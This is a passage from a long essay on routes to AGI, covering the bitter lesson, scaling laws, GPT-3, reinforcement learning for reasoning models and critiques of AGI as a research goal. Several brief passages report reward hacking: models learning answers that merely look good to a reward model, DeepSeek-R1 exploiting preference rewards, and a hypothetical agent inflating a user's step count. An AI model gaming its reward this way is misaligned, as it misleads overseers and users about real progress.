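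Sutton found this pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to statistical ones that did much more calculation. He thought search and learning were the two methods that could use ever more computation. He also advised researchers to stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, since a machine should discover such things for itself. This was nearly the opposite of the advice from Lake and colleagues, who had wanted machines to start with some equivalent of a baby's ideas about objects and people.

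Sutton's lesson supported DeepMind's use of reinforcement learning, which improves with practice. It gave less support to using the brain as a guide, because a general learning rule that researchers took from animals passes Sutton's test but a design based on how people seem to think does not.

The history is a little less clear-cut than the essay suggests. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, but chess masters had helped its engineers tune how it evaluated them. Vision networks still have sliding filters built in, as Sutton acknowledged. The human games AlphaGo trained on turned out to be unnecessary, but they did little harm. The lesson is more useful for judging which methods will last than for deciding what a researcher should do this year.

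### What a doubling buys

A company deciding whether to pay for a larger network needs to know how much it will improve. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights and measured the loss of each one. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss closely followed

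L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that only convert words to and from numbers. A network with 500 million weights should have a loss of about 2.50, which means it typically gives the right word a probability of 8.2 per cent. Doubling it to a billion weights multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95. The new loss is 2.38, and the typical probability rises to 9.3 per cent.

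That is a small gain for twice the size, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found a similar law for computation with an exponent of only 0.05, so halving the loss would take about a million times as much computation. But the improvement was steady, and the details of the network hardly mattered. The loss of a wide network with 6 layers came within 3 per cent of that of a narrower one with 48. An organisation aiming at AGI could therefore do part of its work by raising money for a predictable result instead of waiting for an idea.

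The formula was empirical, and parts of it needed correcting. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues had advised making the network about 5.4 times larger and using 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found it better to increase both about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, beat an earlier DeepMind model four times its size trained with the same amount of computation. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that there is no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats such laws as local fits, with slopes that differ between experiments and a floor below which the loss cannot fall.

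A scaling law predicts only the next network's loss, not whether the network will be able to add, translate or write a program.

### Why predicting text teaches other skills

People have written about almost everything they do, so a network that predicts their writing well has to pick up a good deal of what they know. Suppose the text so far is "48 plus 76 is". A network that has learned only what such sentences look like might give the right answer a probability of 1 in 100. One that can add could give it a probability of nearly 1, which reduces the loss on that word by about ln 100, or 4.6. Nobody has to label the example as arithmetic. The same training applies to predicting the end of a translated sentence, the next line of a program and the name of the murderer in a detective story.

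This also suggests why some skills appear late. If only one word in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by 0.00005. Spelling and grammar affect nearly every sentence, so a small network lowers its loss more by using its weights on those. A larger network has enough weights left to learn rarer skills. Storing a rule for addition takes much less room than memorising the million sums of two numbers below 1,000.

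OpenAI tested how far this could go with GPT-3, a network of 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described each task in the prompt, usually gave between 10 and 100 worked examples, and let the network continue the text. They did not change its weights for any task. The results below are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
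|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Word analogies from a US college entrance test | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Reversing a word that is spelled backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

College applicants had averaged 57 per cent on the analogies. With examples, GPT-3 also got every two-digit addition right, 80 per cent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. A version with 13 billion weights got two-digit sums right only half the time. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, that would be unlikely if it were only looking up answers. When given a made-up word and its definition, such as "farduddle",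 meaning to jump up and down really fast, GPT-3 could use the word sensibly in a sentence.

This was the transfer that DeepMind's game programs lacked. A single set of weights did all these tasks, and what it had learned from ordinary text helped it with puzzles that hardly anyone would have written down. Brown and colleagues thought that GPT-3 might be learning a new task from the prompt or recognising one it had seen in training, and that the balance varied from task to task. The symbol puzzles are the best evidence that it learned from the prompt, because it could rarely do them without examples.

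Like later language models, GPT-3 needed far more words than any person hears. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) puts GPT-3's training data at about 500 billion tokens, or pieces of words, which is more than an average young American child would hear in 50,000 years.

Brown and colleagues expected prediction alone to reach a limit, because it treats every word as equally important and because they thought a useful assistant should take actions towards a goal. Their suggested remedies included learning from human judgements, adding images, and training with reinforcement learning.

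### DeepMind follows

DeepMind had been building language models too, and it applied the same approach to problems it had long worked on, such as games and robot control. *A Generalist Agent* (2022) introduced Gato, one transformer trained on 604 tasks. The researchers turned words, images, button presses and the forces in a robot's joints into a single sequence of tokens, and the network learned to predict the next one. With the same weights, Gato could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat, and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

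Gato learned to act mainly by imitating the recorded behavior of other agents, many of them trained by reinforcement learning. It reached at least half of the expert's score on about 450 of the tasks, so it was broad but often mediocre. It did not clearly meet Legg's 2011 milestone of carrying understanding from one game to another. When the researchers left the Atari game *Boxing* out of the initial training and then trained on it, a network that started from random weights did better than one that had already learned the other tasks.

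OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and millions of people began using a language model directly. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, whose researchers had helped invent the transformer. Hassabis ran the combined Google DeepMind, which released its first Gemini model in December. DeepMind had spent years trying to keep some independence from Google, but its founder was now responsible for Google's main AI product, which was built by a method that his original plan had not put first.

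The speed of progress changed some experienced researchers' minds. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even longer, but no longer thought so. He had two main reasons. First, he thought backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses, because OpenAI's GPT-4 seemed to know far more than any person, yet he estimated that such models had at most about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a brain. Second, thousands of copies of a digital network can each learn something different and share it by combining changes to their weights, while people have to explain things to each other slowly.

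The second reason is very strong. The first shows only that backpropagation can pack a lot of knowledge into each connection, since a child still learns much more from each example. Even so, Hinton's view was striking because he had spent much of his career hoping to learn how the brain works.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind even faster. In June 2022 he described in The Economist how GPT-3 had answered nonsense. Asked when someone had transported the Golden Gate Bridge across Egypt for the second time, it replied "October 2016", and he concluded that it was clueless. About a year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had expected machines to need hundreds of years to match people. He had also thought that a mind depends on loops, in which a system acts on itself, and was shocked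 that a network whose signals run only forwards could do so much. (A language model does have one loop, since it reads back each word it writes.)

Both men had good reason to prefer their old opinions, so their reversals are more informative than a company founder's optimism. But the reversals are evidence of how surprising the models were, not of when AGI will arrive.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

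Reinforcement learning first returned as the last step in training a language model. Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had people compare the model's answers, trained a second network to predict which answers people would prefer, and used that network's score as the reward. This made models much more helpful. But the reward was only an estimate of human opinion, and a model can learn to produce answers that merely look good.

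A simple program can check answers in mathematics and programming. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained to reason at length with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI published few details. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started with a large network that had learned to predict text. The usual next step was to train the network on worked solutions, but DeepSeek skipped it because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model tried. DeepSeek called the resulting model DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

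The researchers instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then give an answer. They gave it one reward for a correct answer and another for using the right format, but did not grade the reasoning. They checked programs by running them on a set of tests.

The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training compared them with one another. If r is the reward for an attempt, its advantage is

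A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the only reward counted is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the words in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely, while limiting how much the model can change at once. Unlike DQN or AlphaZero, the method does not need a network that estimates values.

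If all 16 attempts fail, their advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing. DQN had the same problem with *Montezuma's Revenge*. If the model can already answer a question one time in six, a group of 16 will contain a success about 95 per cent of the time, but if it succeeds one time in a million, only about one group in 60,000 will. Learning to predict human text makes the first successes common enough to learn from, which random play could not do.

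DeepSeek tested the model on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems before this training and 77.9 per cent afterwards. When it answered each problem 16 times and gave its most common answer, it reached 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor. Its answers also became much longer. Without being programmed to, it began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one stage it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often.

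But R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning, was hard to follow, and was not very good at tasks without checkable answers. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, more ordinary training and a second round of reinforcement learning that included human preferences. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when trained on them for longer.

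Other researchers soon reproduced the basic result. The open project *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and found that more complicated rewards were unnecessary.

It is harder to say how much the model learned from reward and how much it already knew. DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller network of 32 billion weights, summarised in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), suggest that the starting network matters. Direct reinforcement learning brought it to 47.0 per cent on the AIME problems, while training it to imitate R1's answers brought it to 72.6. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) reports that for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, random or even incorrect rewards worked like correct ones. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so in those cases the training must have brought out something that was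 already there. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning models have since proved theorems that no person had proved, and so could not have found the proofs in existing text.

### Was the original plan right after all?

DeepMind's researchers had good reason to feel vindicated about reinforcement learning. Many people had dismissed it as a way to win games, but by 2025 every leading laboratory was using it to improve its best models. The founders had not planned on the order, though, in which models first became general by learning from human text and reinforcement learning came afterward. This approach looks much more like the first AlphaGo, which began with human games, than like AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself.

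| | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Network trained on 30 million human positions | Random weights | Network trained on human text |
| Practice | Games against itself | Games against itself | Questions with known answers |
| Main reward | Win or loss | Win or loss | Correct or incorrect answer |

The "Zero" in R1-Zero means only that the model saw no human demonstrations after learning from text. Its reinforcement learning used about 5.3 million attempts, close to the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its first three days. Marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, so all the marks together come to less than a megabyte, whereas the network had already trained on trillions of words.

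Yann LeCun had predicted something like this in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake. Learning to predict unlabelled data was the cake itself, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry. He was right about where most of the information would come from, but reinforcement learning mattered more than his comparison suggests, as the jump from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent shows.

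The record supports one part of the founders' chosen route. Reward worked well for improving systems that already had some ability, but poorly for giving them broad ability in the first place. Neuroscience contributed little to either stage. Legg deserves some separate credit for guessing in 2009 that networks that learn to generate sequences might substitute for the brain's cortex.

### The era of experience

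People who accept this history still disagree about what it implies. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) think human text was a detour and that AI will soon stop relying on it, as AlphaGo Zero stopped relying on human games. They accept that text gave AI a breadth that reinforcement learning had never achieved. Earlier agents had mastered simulations with one clear reward, but could not extend that success to open-ended problems in the real world. However, researchers who switched to human data gave up the ability of a program like AlphaZero to discover things for itself.

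Silver and Sutton argue that the best human data will soon run out, and that human data cannot contain discoveries nobody has made. They conclude that an agent needs data that improves as the agent does. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work. It then generated 100 million more using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

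They want to extend this to ordinary life. Future agents would learn continuously over months or years, act through computers and instruments, and think in whatever form works best, even if it isn't human language. Their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it limits the agent to recipes the expert already appreciates, whereas someone who eats the cake can report whether it tastes good. For a goal like getting fitter, a network would choose which measurements to reward, such as heart rate, sleep and steps, and adjust its choices based on how satisfied the user was.

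Events have partly supported them. The large improvements in mathematics and programming since April 2025 have come largely from practice on tasks whose results can be checked. But the systems that improved were first trained on human text, and they do much of their reasoning in ordinary language.

The plan also looks much harder outside mathematics and software. A proof checker can grade an attempt in seconds, but a person's resting heart rate takes weeks to change. An agent that gets one useful reading a week will have about 50 after a year, compared with R1-Zero's 5.3 million graded attempts. Learning from many users at once would help with what people have in common, but less with what is particular to one person. An agent rewarded for a user's step count could also find a way to inflate the count without making the user fitter.

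### Are language models a dead end?

Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that language models imitate people who understand the world, but don't learn what will happen as a result of their own actions. He also thinks intelligence requires a goal, and that predicting words isn't one because it doesn't change anything. Without a goal, he argues, there is no right or wrong thing to say, so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against. Finally, he objects that a language model stops learning when its developers release it.

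Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable first guess at how to approach a problem, so it gets some answers right and reinforcement learning can build on those. He also pointed out that people depend heavily on imitation. An Arctic hunter, for example, could never work out alone how to make bait, find a seal and prepare the meat safely, and has to copy older people first. Sutton thought imitation was a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals. He said that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

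DeepSeek's experiment supports Patel on the first point. Training on checkable answers gives a model a goal and a standard of correctness, whether or not the earlier stage does. Sutton largely accepted this for mathematics, but said the physical world was different because consequences there have to be learned by observation. The distinction is reasonable, and the poor performance of robots in ordinary homes fits it. His squirrel argument is less convincing. Brooks had also expected language and reasoning to be fairly simple once a machine could sense and move, but so far machines have acquired these abilities in the opposite order.

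Sutton also argued from history that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but in practice they became attached to the knowledge and lost to people who had done without it. AlphaGo is at least a partial exception, since the same laboratory went from training on human games to training without them in under two years. Sutton called the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period, which need not hold for the next.

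His most durable objection is about continual learning. A new employee spends months learning how a company works and what its clients like. A language model can keep notes or hold a lot of text in its prompt, but this normally leaves its weights unchanged. Updating the weights after each conversation does not work well, because new learning damages old knowledge. In 2026 Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to solve this. They describe their approach in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Each weight would have its own learning rate, so that most of them barely change when the network learns something new, and the network would regularly add new units with random weights so that it can keep learning. Elastic weight consolidation, an earlier DeepMind method, also protected important weights, but Sutton and Javed want the network to learn for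 itself which ones should change.

Javed mentioned the programming tool Cursor as a partial exception among current products. It regularly updates a model using data from many users, though this does not let one user teach it something individual. In the same conversation, Sutton said that no system had learned a model of its world and then planned with it, but MuZero did this in 2019. Javed narrowed the claim to systems that discover their own abstract concepts, which makes it easier to defend.

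By then Sutton had also become more generous about language models. He called them an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", though nobody has a way to measure such a share. He now considers them both a positive and a negative example of his own lesson, because they use enormous computation but depend on a finite supply of human writing. This position is more plausible than calling them a dead end.

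### LeCun, Silver and the case for carrying on

LeCun also thinks language models are the wrong foundation, for different reasons. For years he has argued that their mistakes accumulate. If each word has a chance e of taking an answer off course, the chance that an answer of n words stays on course is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1 per cent, the chance that a 500-word answer is correct is less than 1 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a model cannot recover from one, but reasoning models do recover. R1-Zero got most of its AIME problems right in answers that could run to thousands of words, partly because it had learned to stop and check its work.

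LeCun's argument about data is better. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as many bytes through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. Much of that visual data is repetition, and people who are blind from birth become just as intelligent as anyone else, so sight cannot be essential. But text plausibly leaves out much of what people know about handling objects.

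Yann LeCun wants machines to learn world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. His method predicts a compact summary of the next part of a video and ignores details such as the movement of individual leaves. In 2025 his group at Meta trained a world model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it succeeded 65 to 80 per cent of the time. LeCun left Meta at the end of that year and started AMI Labs in Paris to develop the idea. The robot result is promising, particularly because it needed so little robot data. But moving objects on a table is much simpler than housework, and no world model can yet handle nearly as wide a range of tasks as a language model.

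Silver has committed most fully to the old plan. He left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, describes it as an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it opposes large language models as a foundation. It intends to build "superlearners" by reinforcement learning on computers rented from Google. According to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, investors had valued the company at $5 billion by September, and it hoped to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game programs. DeepMind raised £2 million for a similar idea in 2010. Such projects have become much easier to fund, but the valuation does not show that the method works. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go fully defined its environment. Silver has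 to find an equivalent for problems without such rules.

Many people at the largest laboratories expect bigger models, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning to be enough to reach AGI. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as traditionally understood. Hassabis has been more cautious. In December 2025 he said that scaling up current systems would supply at least a key component of AGI and might supply all of it, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), an essay by a Google DeepMind scientist on the further step to superintelligence, also considers several routes: scaling, new technological paradigms, better coordination between agents, and AI that improves itself.

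So far the results favour those who want to keep developing language models. Critics have repeatedly named things these models could not do, and larger or better-trained models have then done many of them. None of the newer companies has shown a system of comparable breadth. But the problems that remain are the ones Sutton and LeCun pointed to, such as learning on the job and acting reliably in unfamiliar physical places, and success at mathematics is weak evidence of how soon anyone will solve them.

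The two sides may also mean different things by a dead end. Patel returned to the subject on the Dwarkesh Podcast and compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but still helped civilisation reach the next source of energy. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn continually from experience, much like the systems Sutton has in mind.

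## 2021 to 2026: The objection that AGI is the wrong goal

Sutton, Silver and Altman disagree about how to build a generally intelligent machine, but they agree that the field should try. Other researchers think AGI would be a poor goal even if it were only a few years away, because people have not settled what it is, whom it is for, or how anyone could tell that it had arrived. Many of these critics also think AGI is distant or dangerous, but this objection doesn't depend on either claim.

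### A museum of everything

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticized AI researchers for presenting benchmarks with a limited set of tasks as measures of general ability. It compared these benchmarks to a museum that Grover visits in a 1974 Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, but it has only a few rooms, such as one for carrots and one for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

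A benchmark is a fixed set of test data with a method for scoring the answers. Raji and colleagues objected to treating a benchmark score as progress towards vision or language understanding in general, though not to using benchmarks for specific tasks such as transcribing speech. One of their examples was ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs that its leader, Fei-Fei Li, called an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". In the 2011 version, 45 per cent of the pictures came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. A Hindi search for pictures of a wedding or a spice returns very different results from an English one.

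Their other main case was GLUE, a set of English tests for "general language understanding". Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30, and chose among them partly on practical grounds such as licensing. They had no theory of what it means to understand a language. Yet when a Microsoft program passed the human score on GLUE's harder successor in January 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

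Adding more tests to a benchmark doesn't make it a measure of general intelligence, because somebody still has to choose the tests and the list is still finite. An average over many tests can also mislead. Raji and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for picking edible mushrooms. A program that scores 99 per cent on irises and 80 on mushrooms has the same average as one with the scores reversed, but it is much more likely to mistake a poisonous mushroom for an edible one.

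This argument is sound against treating any single score as a measure of general ability, but weaker against the idea of general ability itself. A driving test covers only a few roads, yet we still learn something from it about how a person will drive on others. The best evidence that language models are general also comes from outside any fixed list of tasks, since people keep giving them jobs that no test designer thought of. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to test specific abilities, audit which people a system fails, and remove one part of a system to see what it contributes.

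### Six traps

Raji and colleagues had set AGI itself aside, but in 2025 sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profits criticized it directly at a leading machine learning conference. Their paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025), described six traps that make it harder to choose good research goals. Borhane Blili-Hamelin said in an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, that at least the problems with bad science all exist independently of AGI. The argument therefore depends on how much worse the goal of AGI makes these problems.

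The *illusion of consensus* occurs when people use the same word, assume they mean the same thing by it, and so never argue about what they want. Salvaggio (2025), one of the sixteen, gives an example in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, from a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. They started by describing a machine that does "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", changed the description several times, and ended with systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio notes that a calculator could meet the final description.

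Even one company can use two definitions of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it by economically valuable work, but OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it as AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. If a system cured malaria and the cure was given away, that would not count toward the second definition. Events in 2026 have shown this trap more clearly than the others. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia said in September that AGI had arrived, but neither defined it, so nobody could properly check the claim.

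Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also think the goal is *supercharging bad science*. If a claim is vague enough, almost any result can support it. Researchers may explore data, find a pattern, and write as if they had predicted it. They may also confuse showing that a system works with showing why it works. One group, for example, cited a model's ability to link objects to their wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". Salvaggio compares this reasoning to concluding that a bridge understands gravity because it holds up.

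Recent models' mathematical results are somewhat less prone to this trap, because a proof is correct or incorrect whatever we call the machine that found it. Vague language can still exaggerate what the proof implies. A proof shows ability at mathematics, and anyone who calls it a step towards AGI needs a further argument.

*Presuming value-neutrality* means presenting a choice about what matters as a purely technical one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, as an example. Someone has to choose the reference machine, and that choice can reverse the ranking of two agents, even though the formula seems independent of anyone's preferences. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare intelligence to health, a word that also implies a view of what is good for people. A definition based on economic value involves a similar choice, because it leaves out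 unpaid work such as looking after a parent at home.

This criticism applies more to the formal measures than to the companies. OpenAI has said since 2018 that AGI should benefit everyone, and in 2026 Altman argued for giving as many people as possible access to it. Critics may doubt his sincerity, but he is openly stating a political view that others can dispute.

In a *goal lottery*, researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merit. The name echoes Sara Hooker's "hardware lottery", the idea that neural networks revived in the 2010s partly because chips that do many calculations at once had become widely available. For example, researchers who get the top score on a popular benchmark win prestige and money even if the score means little in practice. In an earlier case, the field neglected neural networks for decades while companies invested in expert systems.

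That last example can support either side, because AGI was also a neglected goal in 2010. DeepMind's founders chose it when most investors were confused by it and academics could damage their careers by discussing it, so incentives can't explain where the goal came from. Incentives explain more of its popularity today, including investors' enthusiasm for Silver's new company.

*Generality debt* is like technical debt, the extra work that programmers create for themselves later by taking a shortcut now. A developer who promises that a system will do anything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings that researchers have given to generality, including doing many tasks, being able to learn any task, and coping with data unlike the training data. Salvaggio gives the political example of people who defend using more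 energy now on the grounds that AGI will tell us how to deal with climate change. This puts off a decision that governments could make today.

Language models have partly weakened this objection, since they became useful for many purposes before anyone had chosen a specific one. But someone still has to test them for each use. A hospital that wants to use a general model must find out how often it makes mistakes with that hospital's patients, which can't be inferred from a high average score elsewhere.

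Finally, *normalized exclusion* means leaving out people who have relevant knowledge or will be affected by the results. Salvaggio points out that trade unions have had little input into AGI, even though most people involved expect it to transform work. Students who think AGI is impossible or undesirable also rarely train for a career in building it, so the field tends to filter out doubters. Computing costs exclude others, because even the best universities have only a fraction of the computing power that large companies use.

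The warning about this trap has mostly held up. Outsiders can sometimes take part in the research, since DeepSeek published its training method in 2025 and other groups soon reproduced the basic result. Altman's plan to spread general AI widely would give more people access to it, but that wouldn't give them a say in whether to build it.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, support many goals and methods instead of one, and let more people help choose them, including users, experts in other fields and the workers who label data. If the field still wants a single goal, they suggest "the support and benefit of human beings". This is at least as vague as AGI, and people have disagreed about it for much longer. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues hope that democratic debate could give it a meaning most people would accept as legitimate, but the same debate could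 presumably do that for AGI.

Their case for variety is stronger. In 2010 it would have supported DeepMind, because a few people working on AGI made the field more varied. Now it counts against giving AGI most of the money and computing power.

### Ideology and money

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many people had come to want AGI. They published their answer in 2024, and DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces it. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, a set of overlapping movements concerned with enhancing people, the arrival of superhuman machines or the far future. In their abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics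 tradition of the twentieth century and argue that many of that tradition's discriminatory attitudes, including racism and ableism, remain.

DeepMind's history gives some support to the claim about social ties. Hassabis presented his plan at the Singularity Summit, and his first large investor helped pay for the event. But a goal can be good even if some of the people who shaped it held bad views. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistics of correlation, were committed eugenicists, yet few people would consider this a reason to stop calculating correlations. The seven movements also include people with opposing aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, has called for AI development to be shut down. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all.

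Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on where the idea of AGI came from. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry, but Gebru and Torres write that an undefined system "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". That claim is too strong if it means that testing is useless, since developers can check a general system for particular dangers. But no list of checks will be complete, so safety tests have the same problem that Grover's last door illustrates for benchmarks.

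Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses more on how the promise of AGI raises money. Ordinary hype builds up around a product and fades if the product disappoints. "Deep hype" can sustain attention and investment for years because its promises are so large and so far off that nobody can check them now. People would soon know if a drug like insulin failed, because it has a definite use, but if AGI fails at one thing, its promoters can say it was meant for something else.

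Belsunces Gonçalves finds nine kinds of uncertainty that help sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what people would use it for, when it will come and how it would make money. The others concern its effects on government, the economy, international power, human survival and ethics. In April 2025, investors agreed to put up to $40 billion into OpenAI, a record for a private technology company, with AGI as an explicit aim. President Trump backed Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of computing infrastructure. Military analysts' talk of an AGI race with China makes such projects look necessary and regulation look risky. Warnings of catastrophe can also sustain the promise, because they make the technology seem powerful and present its developers as the people to guard it.

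This is a plausible account of why vagueness can be profitable, but it rests on selected public statements. Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't measure how much investors paid for the hope of AGI and how much they paid for ChatGPT, which already had a huge user base. The theory is also hard to test if optimistic and pessimistic statements both count as hype.

Its clearest prediction is that AGI will always seem just out of reach. The announcements of September 2026 appear to contradict this, since a company can't keep raising money for something it says it already has. But promoters were already promising something beyond AGI. Hendrix reports that Masayoshi Son of SoftBank told Trump in January 2025 that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and that superintelligence was the next goal.

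### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people should plan for AI without organising their plans around AGI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" but compare it to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step usually takes longest. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and working methods.

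If this is right, building AGI will not in itself be a turning point. Hospitals, courts and banks would still need years to learn where they could trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put less effort into preparing for the moment AGI arrives and more into helping institutions withstand accidents and misuse, and into keeping people in control of particular uses.

Driverless taxis fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well, since companies have needed many years to extend them from one city to the next. Programming fits it less well, because a programmer can start using an AI tool the same afternoon. The main difficulty is that AGI, by most definitions, could do the adapting too. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but a machine that can do whatever people can do might. Narayanan and Kapoor expect laws, caution and the need to learn from real use to slow adoption anyway. This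 seems likely in medicine and less likely in businesses where mistakes do little harm.

### What 475 researchers preferred

Many researchers share some of these doubts. In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) reported a survey of 475 AI researchers. According to Salvaggio, 77 per cent prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits "over the direct pursuit of AGI".

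The wording makes this result less informative than it sounds. Hardly anyone favours unacceptable risks, and a person could want AGI and believe that its benefits justify the dangers. The survey shows that most of these researchers would not accept unlimited risk to pursue AGI, but it doesn't show that they consider AGI the wrong goal.

In the same survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Their answers express doubt about the method, and depend on what they counted as a current approach. Someone who took the phrase to mean only training larger networks on more text could give this answer and still expect AGI soon from models that also learn by reinforcement.

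### A proof that nobody can learn to copy people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to have something much stronger than a survey. They announced a mathematical proof that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could ever finish it. A method that takes n³ steps needs a million when n is 100. One that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

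They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs, each made of a situation and something a person might do in it. A string of up to n binary digits describes each situation. Ingenia wants a program A, no larger than some limit, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

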